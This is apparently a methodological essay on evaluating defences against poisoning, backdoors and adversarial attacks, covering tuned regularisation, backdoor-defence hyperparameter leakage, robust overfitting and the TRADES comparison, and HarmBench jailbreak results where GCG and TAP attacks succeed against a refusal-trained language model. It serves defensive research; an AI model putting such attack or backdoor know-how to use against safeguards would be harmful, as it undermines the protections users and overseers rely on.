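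$$\max_P\min_\lambda L(P,\lambda)\;\le\;\min_\lambda\max_P L(P,\lambda)\;\le\;\max_P L(P,\lambda_0).$$

On the right, the defender keeps $\lambda_0$ and the attacker optimises against it. In the middle, the defender commits to the strength with the smallest worst-case loss. On the left, the defender tunes after the poison has arrived, as usually happens in practice. So if both sides could optimise perfectly, a defender who tunes on the trusted set would never do worse on it than one with a fixed setting. Experiments are still needed to measure the difference and to check whether it carries over to test data.

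The main experiments use three two-class problems. The poison replaces up to 1,750 of the 5,000 training images (35%). All results are averages over ten random splits.

| Task | Training | Trusted validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros against eights | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing photographs), trousers against pullovers | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes against frogs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

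For each way of setting $\lambda$, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues crafted a separate attack and measured the error of logistic regression on the test images.

| Regularisation | Error without an attack | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises steeply |
| Cross-validated on clean data | Low | Rises steeply |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher, above all on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
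| Tuned on the trusted images | About as low as with no regularisation | Rises moderately, ending close to the very high fixed value |

The tuned $\lambda$ grew as the attacker added poison and then levelled off. A toy example with two classes of 16 points each shows why. One poison point can move an unregularised boundary a long way but hardly moves a strongly regularised one. When the researchers moved the poison point around the plane and retuned $\lambda$ each time, the best $\lambda$ was largest where the point would otherwise have done the most harm.

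In an earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a small neural network learned to tell dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, with 512 training images and 171 trusted ones. With weak fixed regularisation, its test error rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poison. With regularisation tuned on the trusted images, the error rose only moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the training data were poison.

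Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that experiments with fixed regularisation give an overly pessimistic view of robustness. They mainly criticise a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues, which found linear classifiers very vulnerable whatever type of regularisation they used, but kept its strength, $\lambda$, constant as the poison increased. The criticism holds for a defender who has trusted data and retunes $\lambda$, but the pessimistic figure is accurate for an organisation that never does. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), a workshop version, therefore advises organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

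The tuned models may also look more robust than they are because the joint search produced weaker poison than the search against a fixed $\lambda$. The attacker's problem is harder when $\lambda$ also changes, and gradient steps find at best a local solution. One could check for this by attacking the tuned models from many starting points, or by testing each defender against every set of poison found in the study.

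Regularisation helped neural networks more than logistic regression, probably because an attacker has more ways to change the decision boundary of a flexible model. The team also let $\lambda$ differ between the layers of a network. The test error was almost the same as with a single $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ rose faster for the later layers as the amount of poison increased, which suggests that the attack affects those layers most.

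Stronger regularisation isn't a safe default, though. It lowers clean accuracy, and Koh and colleagues found cases in which it made filters for suspicious training points less effective. Their result doesn't contradict the one here, because only their attacker has to get past such filters.

### If the attacker sees or corrupts the trusted data

The experiments above assume that the attacker can read the trusted set, since both sides optimise on it. This lets the attacker anticipate how the defender will tune. But poison optimised on 500 images overfits them, as happened with the emails in the Enron experiment, so it does less damage on new images.

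Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set, which the attacker could also read. More trusted data didn't always help the defender. Without regularisation, a larger set led to a higher test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the attacker had more data to learn from. With tuned regularisation, a smaller set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a higher one on CIFAR-10.

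They didn't test a defender who keeps the trusted set secret, which would be worth doing because a defender has no reason to publish it. The attacker would then optimise on a separate sample, which might be larger than the trusted set, and the damage on fresh inputs could rise or fall. In the inequalities above, an attacker who reads the trusted set maximises the loss on that set, which does not necessarily maximise the error on new data.

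Corrupting the trusted set is more serious. The calculation for cross-validation applies again, with $\varepsilon$ now the share of bad points in the trusted set. For the two settings with clean errors of 12% and 4%, the defender starts to prefer the wrong one once $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ exceeds the 8-point gap between them, which takes about 37 of 500 trusted images. The strongest attack in the main experiments needed 1,750 poisoned training images. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an uncorrupted trusted set throughout, and note only that trusted data of limited quality may limit the model's performance.

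Trusted data is an extra resource for a defender, so a comparison of defences is fair only if every defence receives the same trusted examples and may use them for tuning.

### Why clean data cannot tune a backdoor defence

A model with a well-made backdoor labels ordinary images correctly, so a defender cannot use trusted clean images to check whether a defence has removed the backdoor. This makes fine-pruning, one of the oldest backdoor defences, hard to tune. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the network a little more on clean data. The defender has to decide how much to remove. With only clean images, the defender can tell when pruning begins to hurt accuracy but not when it has removed the backdoor.

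An experimenter who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, so the obvious way to tune a pruning defence is to stamp the trigger on the test images, try several pruning rates and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate. The reported rate is then too low, partly because the lowest of several scores is likely to be low by chance. This part of the error stays below one percentage point with 20 pruning rates and 10,000 images.

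The procedure also assumes that the defender has the trigger and knows which class it leads to. Adding more test images doesn't reduce the error from this assumption. The assumption is also odd, because a defender who had the trigger wouldn't need fine-pruning. They could reject every input that carries the trigger, or retrain the network on correctly labelled images stamped with it.

The same applies to detection thresholds, but clean data is more useful for setting them. STRIP inspects inputs as they arrive and blends each one with other images. If the predicted label hardly changes, the input probably carries a trigger that overrides everything else. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) set STRIP's threshold to reject 3% of clean inputs, which can be done without any triggered inputs. At that threshold, STRIP let through 10% of the faces carrying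 a sunglasses trigger, but 100% of the traffic signs carrying a Post-it note.

Veldanda and Garg gave an early account of what goes wrong when defences depend on knowledge of the attack. Fine-pruning had worked against a sunglasses backdoor in its original evaluation. When they trained a network with the same trigger but different settings, such as another learning rate, clean images also activated the parts of the network that carried the backdoor, and pruning failed, reducing the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. So a pruning rate tuned on one backdoored network may not transfer even to another network with the same trigger.

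The researchers ran several defences against nine backdoor attacks and counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate was below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded against one attack. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, succeeded against three, but in two of those cases the researchers had to tell it the target class, which they call "oracular knowledge". Another defence required the size and position of the trigger as inputs. It cut the success rate of the sunglasses attack to 1.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 77.6%.

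Veldanda and Garg recommend that the attacker tune its hyperparameters to evade the defence and the defender tune its own to stop the attack. They suggest looking for a game-theoretic equilibrium between the two. This is the same idea as the minimax problem for regularisation, except that the defender's objective cannot come from clean trusted data.

Some recent papers still give little detail about tuning. The defence in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) retrains a backdoored network with an extra penalty on movement towards the target class. The penalty's weight, 10, and one other setting came from a "manual grid search". A smaller weight preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor working, and a larger one did the reverse. A defender without the trigger could have measured only the effect on clean accuracy.

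To use the basic version of this defence, the defender must know the target class or try to infer it with a method such as Neural Cleanse. The researchers also tested a version that doesn't require the target class, and comparing the two shows roughly how much knowing it helps. Against the BadNets attack, which stamps a small patch on the image, the attack success rate after the defence was 0.28% with the target class and 0.32% without it. On face photographs with a tattoo as the trigger, the rates were 2.4% and 3.8%, but clean accuracy was 86.5% with the target class and only 74.3% without it. Attack success rates alone would therefore not show most of the benefit of knowing the target class.

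### Planting one's own backdoor

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes how a defender can tune a backdoor defence without knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender uses the trusted data to plant a simple BadNets backdoor in a model of their own. Since they know this trigger, they can measure both clean accuracy and attack success while running the defence. Lukas and Kerschbaum say that, to their knowledge, nobody had set backdoor defences' hyperparameters systematically before.

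Lukas and Kerschbaum searched a grid of defence settings and kept the one that gave the lowest attack success rate while losing at most 2 points of clean accuracy. They repeated the search for each dataset, network and amount of trusted data, then kept the chosen settings fixed for every attack in the study.

The table shows the attack success rates they measured on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with 500 trusted images (1% of the training set). Pivotal tuning, their own defence, pushes the network's internal representations away from their old values while keeping its parameters close to where they were. Weight decay trains the network further on trusted data with regularisation. Attention distillation trains the network to imitate a copy of itself that has already had some training on clean data.

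| Attack | No defence | Pivotal tuning | Weight decay | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100 | 3 | 13 | 69 | 98 |
| Adaptive blend | 94 | 0 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive patch | 100 | 0 | 12 | 100 | 76 |
| Adversarial trigger | 98 | 1 | 64 | 95 | 95 |
| Reflections | 38 | 3 | 6 | 29 | 26 |
| Image warping | 29 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The BadNets row is the easiest test of the settings, because the defender tuned on an attack of the same type. The other rows show how well the settings work against other types of attack. With weight decay, the results range from 6% for reflections to 64% for the adversarial trigger. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

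The table doesn't show how much the defences would have gained from tuning on the real triggers. Weight decay may have failed against the adversarial trigger because its settings suited BadNets, or because no setting would have worked. A second grid search for each attack, using its actual trigger, would separate these explanations. The difference in attack success between the two searches would measure the bias from knowing the trigger.

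Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, come close to this comparison. Their attack gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own trigger, so the attacker can make the model assign an image to any class. They applied four defences with the settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had tuned on BadNets. With 5,000 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 95.5% before the defences and between 94.5% and 95.2% after them. With 2,000, it fell from 80.1% to between 70.1% and 73.9%.

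For further training and fine-pruning, they also tuned the settings themselves and found no significant improvement. In this case, the defences failed because they were too weak for the attack, not because of poor settings. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that a defence can partly remove, where the choice of settings can matter more.

They had to change one inherited setting, the pruning rate, because it lowered clean accuracy by more than the permitted 2 points. They reduced it to 0.1%, the highest rate that stayed within the limit. A real defender could make the same adjustment with trusted clean images, so it uses no information about the attack.

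Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each defence when accuracy on clean test data had fallen by more than 2 points, but in deployment the defender would have to estimate this drop from trusted images that the defence hadn't trained on. Even if all 500 were available for this, an accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about one point, so the defender could easily stop too early or too late. On ImageNet, 1% of the training set is more than 12,000 images, so the problem largely disappears.

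They record clean accuracy and attack success repeatedly while a defence runs, and define its effectiveness as the lowest expected attack success rate within the accuracy limit. If they took the minimum over the checkpoints of a single run, they effectively used the real trigger to choose when to stop. Fixing the stopping step during the search on the planted backdoor would avoid this.

How well self-planting works also depends on which backdoor the defender plants. BadNets is simple, visible and well known, and an attacker who expects defenders to tune on it can use a different backdoor. A defender could plant several kinds of backdoor and choose the settings that work best against the one that is hardest to defend against. This takes more computing time but still uses no information about the actual attack.

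### How 183 papers evaluated their defences

The largest survey of such practices is *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on backdoor defences. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that researchers had estimated most hyperparameters experimentally "without providing a clear strategy to choose them in an unknown scenario". This is their overall judgement from reading the papers and rebuilding the defences. They don't count how many teams tuned on test triggers, so we can't tell from the survey how common that form of leakage is.

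Other results in the survey suggest that the settings may depend heavily on a few common test conditions. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and blended triggers, which mix a faint pattern into the whole image. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. A default setting in published code has probably been tuned to some extent against BadNets on CIFAR-10, even if a later user never changes it.

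Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences (15 by some of their counts) with the default settings from the official code. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four network architectures and five attacks. The attacker poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data in most cases, and some runs had no poison. Of more than 3,000 runs, 2,798 succeeded, and these took more than 170 days of computing time.

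The results varied enormously between datasets. The table gives averages for CIFAR-100, in per cent, for six of the defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| Attention distillation | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
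| BadExpert | 82.4 | 82.1 | 73.9 |

AIBD almost eliminated the backdoor, but only because it had destroyed the classifier. BadExpert kept the classifier intact but left most of the backdoor working. Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the data before training, did badly here: its clean accuracy was 12.6% even without an attack. On ImageNet, however, Metasift was the only defence that worked well, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%.

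To measure this instability, Abad and colleagues define a mean absolute difference score. For one experimental set-up, let $a_i$ be the attack success rate on dataset $i$ and $\mu$ its average over the $m$ datasets. The score for that set-up is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|a_i-\mu|,$$

and the score for a defence is the average over all set-ups. A defence that left attack success rates of 10%, 40% and 70% on the three datasets would score 20 points.

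Most defences had high scores, which means their success depended heavily on the dataset. Three scored close to zero, but on ImageNet two of these reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed to run properly. A defence that ruins every model equally can score well when the score is based only on attack success, so the score should be reported with clean accuracy.

Chance also affected the comparisons. When the team repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A researcher who tuned on one run per setting could therefore choose a setting that only did well by chance.

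### Equal tuning effort

Abad and colleagues recommend that a new defence use its default settings if its competitors use theirs, and that researchers who tune the new defence put the same effort into tuning every other one. This guards against a common way of exaggerating progress, in which a team tunes its own method for weeks and runs the older ones once.

A comparison of defences needs both equal tuning effort and tuning data that a real defender would have. A team could give every defence 20 attempts on the real trigger, but the results would still overstate how well all of them work. The ranking might change too, because a defence with many sensitive settings gains more from tuning on the real trigger than one with few.

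The team calls default settings the only fair and realistic choice for its experiments, but admits that they probably led it to underestimate several defences. The defaults seem unrealistic, because any defender who ran Metasift on CIFAR-100 and got 12.6% accuracy would notice from a few dozen trusted images and change something. Using them does make the comparison easy to run and reproduce, and it keeps the evaluator from tuning on the test triggers. But the scores then measure only the code as published, and a defence with badly chosen defaults might do much better if a competent defender tuned it.

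The strongest argument for using default settings is the computing time that tuning requires. Trying 20 settings in every run of the study would have taken more than nine years of computing time. Tuning on a planted backdoor takes much less, because the defender needs only one search for each combination of defence, dataset and network, whatever the attack or the amount of poison. With 16 defences, three datasets and four networks, trying 20 settings for each combination would add 3,840 runs, somewhat more than the study itself.

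## Choosing adversarially trained models by their test score

Adversarial training is easier to tune than a backdoor defence because the defender can run an attack on any labelled images, so a validation set taken from the training data is enough. Even so, one of the field's best-known comparisons depended on choosing when to stop training, apparently by the test score.

### Robust overfitting

A network sees its whole training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss on attacked training images,

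$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),$$

and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers commonly start with a high learning rate and cut it tenfold partway through.

In ordinary deep learning, test loss tends to keep improving during training, so the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust test error drops just after the first learning rate cut and then climbs, while robust training error keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

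Logs in their code repository, *robust overfitting*, show the pattern epoch by epoch. In one run on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the cut comes at the end of epoch 59. Errors are in per cent.

| Epoch | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Clean error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 26.6 |
| 60 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| 64 (best) | 43.7 | 47.4 | 18.9 |
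| 109 (last) | 36.1 | 51.9 | 16.7 |

By the end of training, the network has lost nearly all the robustness it gained from the cut. Attacking held-out images is the only way to detect this loss, since the training error and the clean test error are both at their lowest when robustness on new images is poor.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which affects networks trained against a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives an example in which robust accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, although the network still resisted the single-step attack. Testing the network with a stronger attack on the training images would reveal catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

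Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The end-of-training figures are averages over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
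| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row comes from continuing to train a public model, whose error swung widely between epochs. On CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the effect and made the best checkpoint worse. Larger networks were more robust overall, but the gap between the best and last checkpoints remained. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds the effect much less pronounced when the attacker is held to a smaller limit of 2/255.

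*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looks at the test images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack but the last checkpoint does not. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still labels more than 95% of these images correctly, but smaller changes to them are now enough to make it misclassify them.

### The TRADES comparison

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It minimises

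$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathcal L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed alterations of $x$. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises the network if its prediction changes under attack, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. With $\beta=6$, Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, against 53.0% for an earlier network from plain adversarial training. A lead of 9.6 points looked like a major advance.

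Rice and colleagues concluded that the 43.4% came from the checkpoint with the best test score. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the released code stops after 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice's team reran the training, the checkpoint just after that cut had the lowest robust test error of all 100 epochs. It's hard to see how anyone would choose that stopping point without checking robustness on held-out images, although we can't tell from the code alone which images were used.

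TRADES had a robust error of 50.6% at the end of a 200-epoch training schedule. The main text compares this with 44.1% at the best checkpoint, and the conference version by Rice and colleagues repeats both figures, but they seem to come from different attacks. The repository's log lists robust errors of 45.0% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, both measured with the team's own, slightly stronger attack, so the rise under a single attack is 5.6 points.

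Plain adversarial training with its checkpoint chosen in the same way reached 42.3% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly better than the published TRADES result. Under the team's own attack, the four possible figures are:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |

Plain adversarial training leads TRADES by 1.8 points when both use their best checkpoints, and TRADES leads by 0.8 when both use their last. Comparing the best checkpoint of one method with the last of the other puts TRADES ahead by 6.4 points or plain training ahead by 7.4, depending on which method gets its best. The published robust error for TRADES, 43.4%, is 8.0 points lower than the 51.4% for fully trained plain adversarial training, but almost all of that gap comes from the choice of checkpoint.

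In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that Rice's plain networks beat the earlier one even without early stopping, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't fully explain the improvement. They traced much of it to weight decay, a form of regularisation. Rice's team had used a strength of 0.0005 for plain training, while the TRADES code used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both strengths, kept the checkpoint from each run that did best under a ten-step attack, and measured its robust error with AutoAttack.

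| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| 0.0005 | 47.8 | 46.2 |

TRADES leads by about 2 points in each row. Plain training scores higher only if it gets the better weight decay and TRADES gets the worse one, as in Rice's comparison. The original paper exaggerated the advantage of TRADES, but the claim that early stopping accounts for all of it was also exaggerated. A real difference of about 2 points seems likely, though each entry appears to come from one training run.

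### How much looking at the test set helped

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score is leakage, even when it is done for both methods being compared. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a network on the rest. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the held-out images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint from the same run with the best test score.

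This 0.2-point difference is not purely tuning bias. Write $\hat e$ for error on the test set, $e$ for error on fresh images, and $v$ and $t$ for the checkpoints chosen on validation and test data. Since nobody used the test set to choose $v$, its score is unbiased, and on average

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat e(v)-\hat e(t)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[e(v)-e(t)\big]}_{\text{a worse choice}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[e(t)-\hat e(t)\big]}_{\text{tuning bias}}.$$

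Choosing on 1,000 images is less reliable than choosing on 10,000, so the first term is probably positive and the bias is probably smaller than the whole gap. A single run can't estimate either term precisely. If the two checkpoints disagree on 5% of the test images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.2 points. Still, the result fits the small best-of-$k$ bias expected for closely related models.

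The log for the run in the first table shows why the exact choice of epoch matters so little. Robust test error was 47.38%, 47.37% and 47.39% at epochs 63, 64 and 67, and it varied by only about one percentage point from epoch 60 to epoch 71. Validation error therefore only has to be accurate enough to pick an epoch in this range, not the best one.

Mismatched checkpoints therefore distorted the results roughly forty times as much as choosing checkpoints on the test set did. A paper with no leakage can still mislead if it stops its own method early but trains the competing method to the end. A paper that picks every checkpoint on the test set will report errors that are slightly too low, but its comparisons may be roughly right.

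### When the epochs really differ

Rice and colleagues also added 500,000 training images from outside CIFAR-10, labeled by an ordinary classifier. With this semi-supervised training, robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and was 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

At first sight, the gap of 6.9 points looks like severe selection bias. But sampling noise on 10,000 test images is only about 0.5 points, so it can't produce swings of this size. The networks themselves must have changed from one epoch to the next. If true errors and sampling noise both roughly follow normal distributions, the expected luck in a score that beats the average by $g$ is

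$$g\,\frac{\sigma^2}{V},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sampling noise and $V$ the variance of the observed scores. With $g=6.9$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $V=4.3^2$, the luck comes to about 0.1 points. Nearly all of the improvement should therefore carry over to new images.

But a defender needs held-out data to obtain that improvement. Rice's team found the 40.2% on the test set and gave no equivalent validation-set figure. By the same reasoning, 1,000 validation images, with sampling noise of 1.6 points, should preserve more than nine-tenths of the gain. The 47.1% average applies to a defender who stops at an arbitrary late epoch. Comparing it with the 46.9% from validation-based early stopping would suggest that the extra images were useless, while comparing the best checkpoints, 40.2% and 46.7%, suggests that they helped a lot.

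The cause of the swings is less clear. In the released training script, one line pairs the additional images with the labels of CIFAR-10's training images instead of the labels the classifier had assigned. If this version of the code produced the published results, half of every training batch had essentially random labels. That might explain the swings, but it would make the low best error surprising. The experiment needs to be rerun with that line corrected.

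### Were the alternatives tuned on test error?

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with other remedies for overfitting. These included cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also tested $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties, which discourage large parameters.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
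| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |

(The paper gives 55.2% for the $\ell_2$ penalty in the main text and 51.4% in the appendix. The conference version keeps the 55.2%, and either figure is worse than early stopping.)

Each remedy has a strength to tune, such as the size of the blanked-out square. The paper describes these settings as optimally chosen and plots them against test error, and the repository lists only one CIFAR-10 experiment as a validation run, so the team appears to have tuned the remedies on test data. This makes the remedies' errors look too low. Early stopping used held-out validation data and still beat the remedies' final checkpoints, so the leakage can't have produced the paper's conclusion. The leakage could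 matter in the best-checkpoint column, where three of the remedies are within 0.4 points of one another.

A search over learning-rate schedules is more exposed to tuning bias. The team tried 13 combinations of starting rate, final rate and time of the cut, and the best test error fell from 46.7% with the default to 46.0%. According to the logs, the validation option was off for this search. If pairs of these networks disagree on 10% of the test images, the best of 13 equally good ones would beat the average by about 0.4 points through luck, so perhaps half of the 0.7-point gain would disappear on new images.

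### What later papers report

Rice and colleagues urged researchers to choose models using validation sets. Pang and colleagues also recommended tuning on validation sets, although they seem to have picked their own checkpoints by test accuracy. Of the 21 training methods whose settings they tabulated, only TRADES and Rice's version of plain training stopped early. Some of the others used short schedules that ended soon after a cut in the learning rate, which has much the same effect as early stopping.

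More recent work often reports results for both the best and the last checkpoint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this, choosing the best checkpoint on a held-out validation set. Its new method, BETA-AT, performs about as well as older methods at the best checkpoint and much better at the last, which shows that its main benefit is stability late in training. Reporting only the last checkpoint would have made BETA-AT look far more robust than the older methods.

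*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images after every epoch, uses the results for early stopping, and keeps stronger attacks for the final evaluation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a newer training algorithm and finds that large gaps between the best and last checkpoints can still occur. It recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation images, measured against every type of attack that the final score covers. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore follow or recommend good practice, but these few examples don't establish how common it is.

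Reporting the last checkpoint doesn't rule out leakage either, because researchers may have used the test set to choose how long to train. Rice's team found that a 50-epoch schedule with a rising and falling learning rate could avoid robust overfitting when training against a single-step attack. Its final robust error was 53.2%, compared with 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The network underperformed when trained for too few epochs and overfitted when trained for too many.

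### What a validation set costs

Holding out 1,000 images removes 2% of CIFAR-10's training data. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, the network trained on the remaining 49,000 images had a best test error of 46.7%, the same as one trained with the default schedule on all 50,000. Results with extra data also suggest the effect is small. Rice and colleagues cite an error of 38.5% for a large network trained with 500,000 additional images, about 5 points lower than without them. If error falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, losing 1,000 images would raise it by less than 0.1 points and losing 5,000 by about 0.2.

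A validation set of 1,000 images is enough to detect robust overfitting. If one of two checkpoints is right and the other wrong on 10% of images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1 point, far less than the 8-point rise in error from overfitting. Choosing between training methods that differ by half a point takes more than 5,000 images, because at the same rate of disagreement the standard error with 5,000 is still 0.45 points.

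Monitoring a small validation set also saves computing time. In the logged runs, attacking all 10,000 test images took about 52 seconds per epoch, on top of 278 seconds of training. Attacking 1,000 validation images would take about 5 seconds.

The stopping rule also matters. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of ordinary training, distinguishes post-hoc selection from patience-based stopping. In the first, the researcher trains for a fixed number of epochs and then picks the checkpoint with the best validation score. In the second, training ends once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. Patience-based stopping is risky in adversarial training because the largest improvement comes only when the learning rate falls. In the run from the first table, robust test error reached 52.9% at epoch 34 and didn't improve again until epoch 59. If validation error had followed the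 same course, a patience of 20 epochs would have ended training before the learning rate fell and missed the drop to 47.4%.

Researchers who want to train on every image can use a validation set to find the best epoch, then train a new network on all the data for that many epochs. This doubles the computing time and leaves no held-out images for checking the new network before the final test. It should work when error changes smoothly from epoch to epoch, as in plain adversarial training. It would be risky with the semi-supervised method, because an epoch that is good in one run could easily be bad in the next.

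## Holding out attacks as well as inputs

A validation set stops a defender from tuning to particular test images, but the defender can still tune to a particular attack. Suppose a team trains a classifier against projected gradient descent, picks the checkpoint that best resists it on validation images, and reports robust accuracy under the same attack on test images. The test images weren't used for training or selection, so the reported figure is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under that attack. But readers usually want to know how the classifier would do against attackers who can use other methods.

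### New inputs and new attacks

A defence's results on new inputs under a familiar attack can be very different from its results under a new attack, whether or not the inputs are new. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) showed this with a language model in *HarmBench*. They trained the model, called R2D2, to refuse harmful requests while an automated attack, GCG, kept rewriting those requests. They then tested it on HarmBench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse, using GCG and 15 other methods.

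HarmBench reserves some requests for development and the rest for testing. The paper's table, which covers only text requests, gives success rates for the test requests and for all requests together, so readers can work out the rates for the development requests by subtraction.

| | GCG (used in training) | TAP (a different automated attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 development requests | 2.5% | 56.3% |
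| 320 test requests | 6.3% | 61.9% |

Moving to new requests raised GCG's success rate by about 4 points, which could be due to chance because there were so few development requests. Changing the attack raised the success rate by more than 50 points.

Against Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, GCG succeeded on 69.4% of the test requests and TAP on 67.8%, which suggests that TAP is not simply a stronger attack. The training therefore removed most of the model's weakness to GCG but lowered TAP's success rate by only about 6 percentage points. Testing R2D2 only with GCG would not have revealed this, even on properly held-out requests.

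### Attacks do not come from a distribution

A score on test inputs carries over to future inputs because both come from the same distribution. Researchers invent attacks, often to break a particular defence, rather than sampling them from a distribution, and a real attacker can pick whichever works best. If a defence survives an attack that the team kept out of development, the team learns how it does against that attack and perhaps similar ones, but can't put a standard error on how it will do against a new one.

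Averaging over many attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which attacks are included. Seven of HarmBench's 16 methods optimise the text of a request directly, as GCG does. The other nine include TAP and, as a baseline, the unmodified request. The table shows averages of the published success rates on the test requests, in per cent, for R2D2 and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat.

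| | Seven methods of GCG's type | Nine other methods | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2.8 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 11.7 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

A benchmark that averaged over the first seven methods would rank R2D2 well ahead, and one that averaged over the other nine would rank it far behind. Neither average estimates how often future attackers will succeed. The highest success rate on the list, 61.9% for R2D2 and 30.3% for Llama, is a safer summary. It also depends on the list, but adding an attack cannot lower it, so it remains a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

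Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a mathematical theorem and its evaluation to the proof, since the evaluation has to show that no attack can succeed. They argue that readers should assume a defence is not robust until the evaluation gives good reason to think otherwise. By that standard, the failure of one held-out attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

A held-out attack is more useful for detecting tuning. If a defence does much worse under it than under the development attack, and an undefended model does not, the team has probably tuned the defence to the development attack. If the team changes the defence after seeing the result, the held-out attack becomes another development attack and can't be used for this check again.

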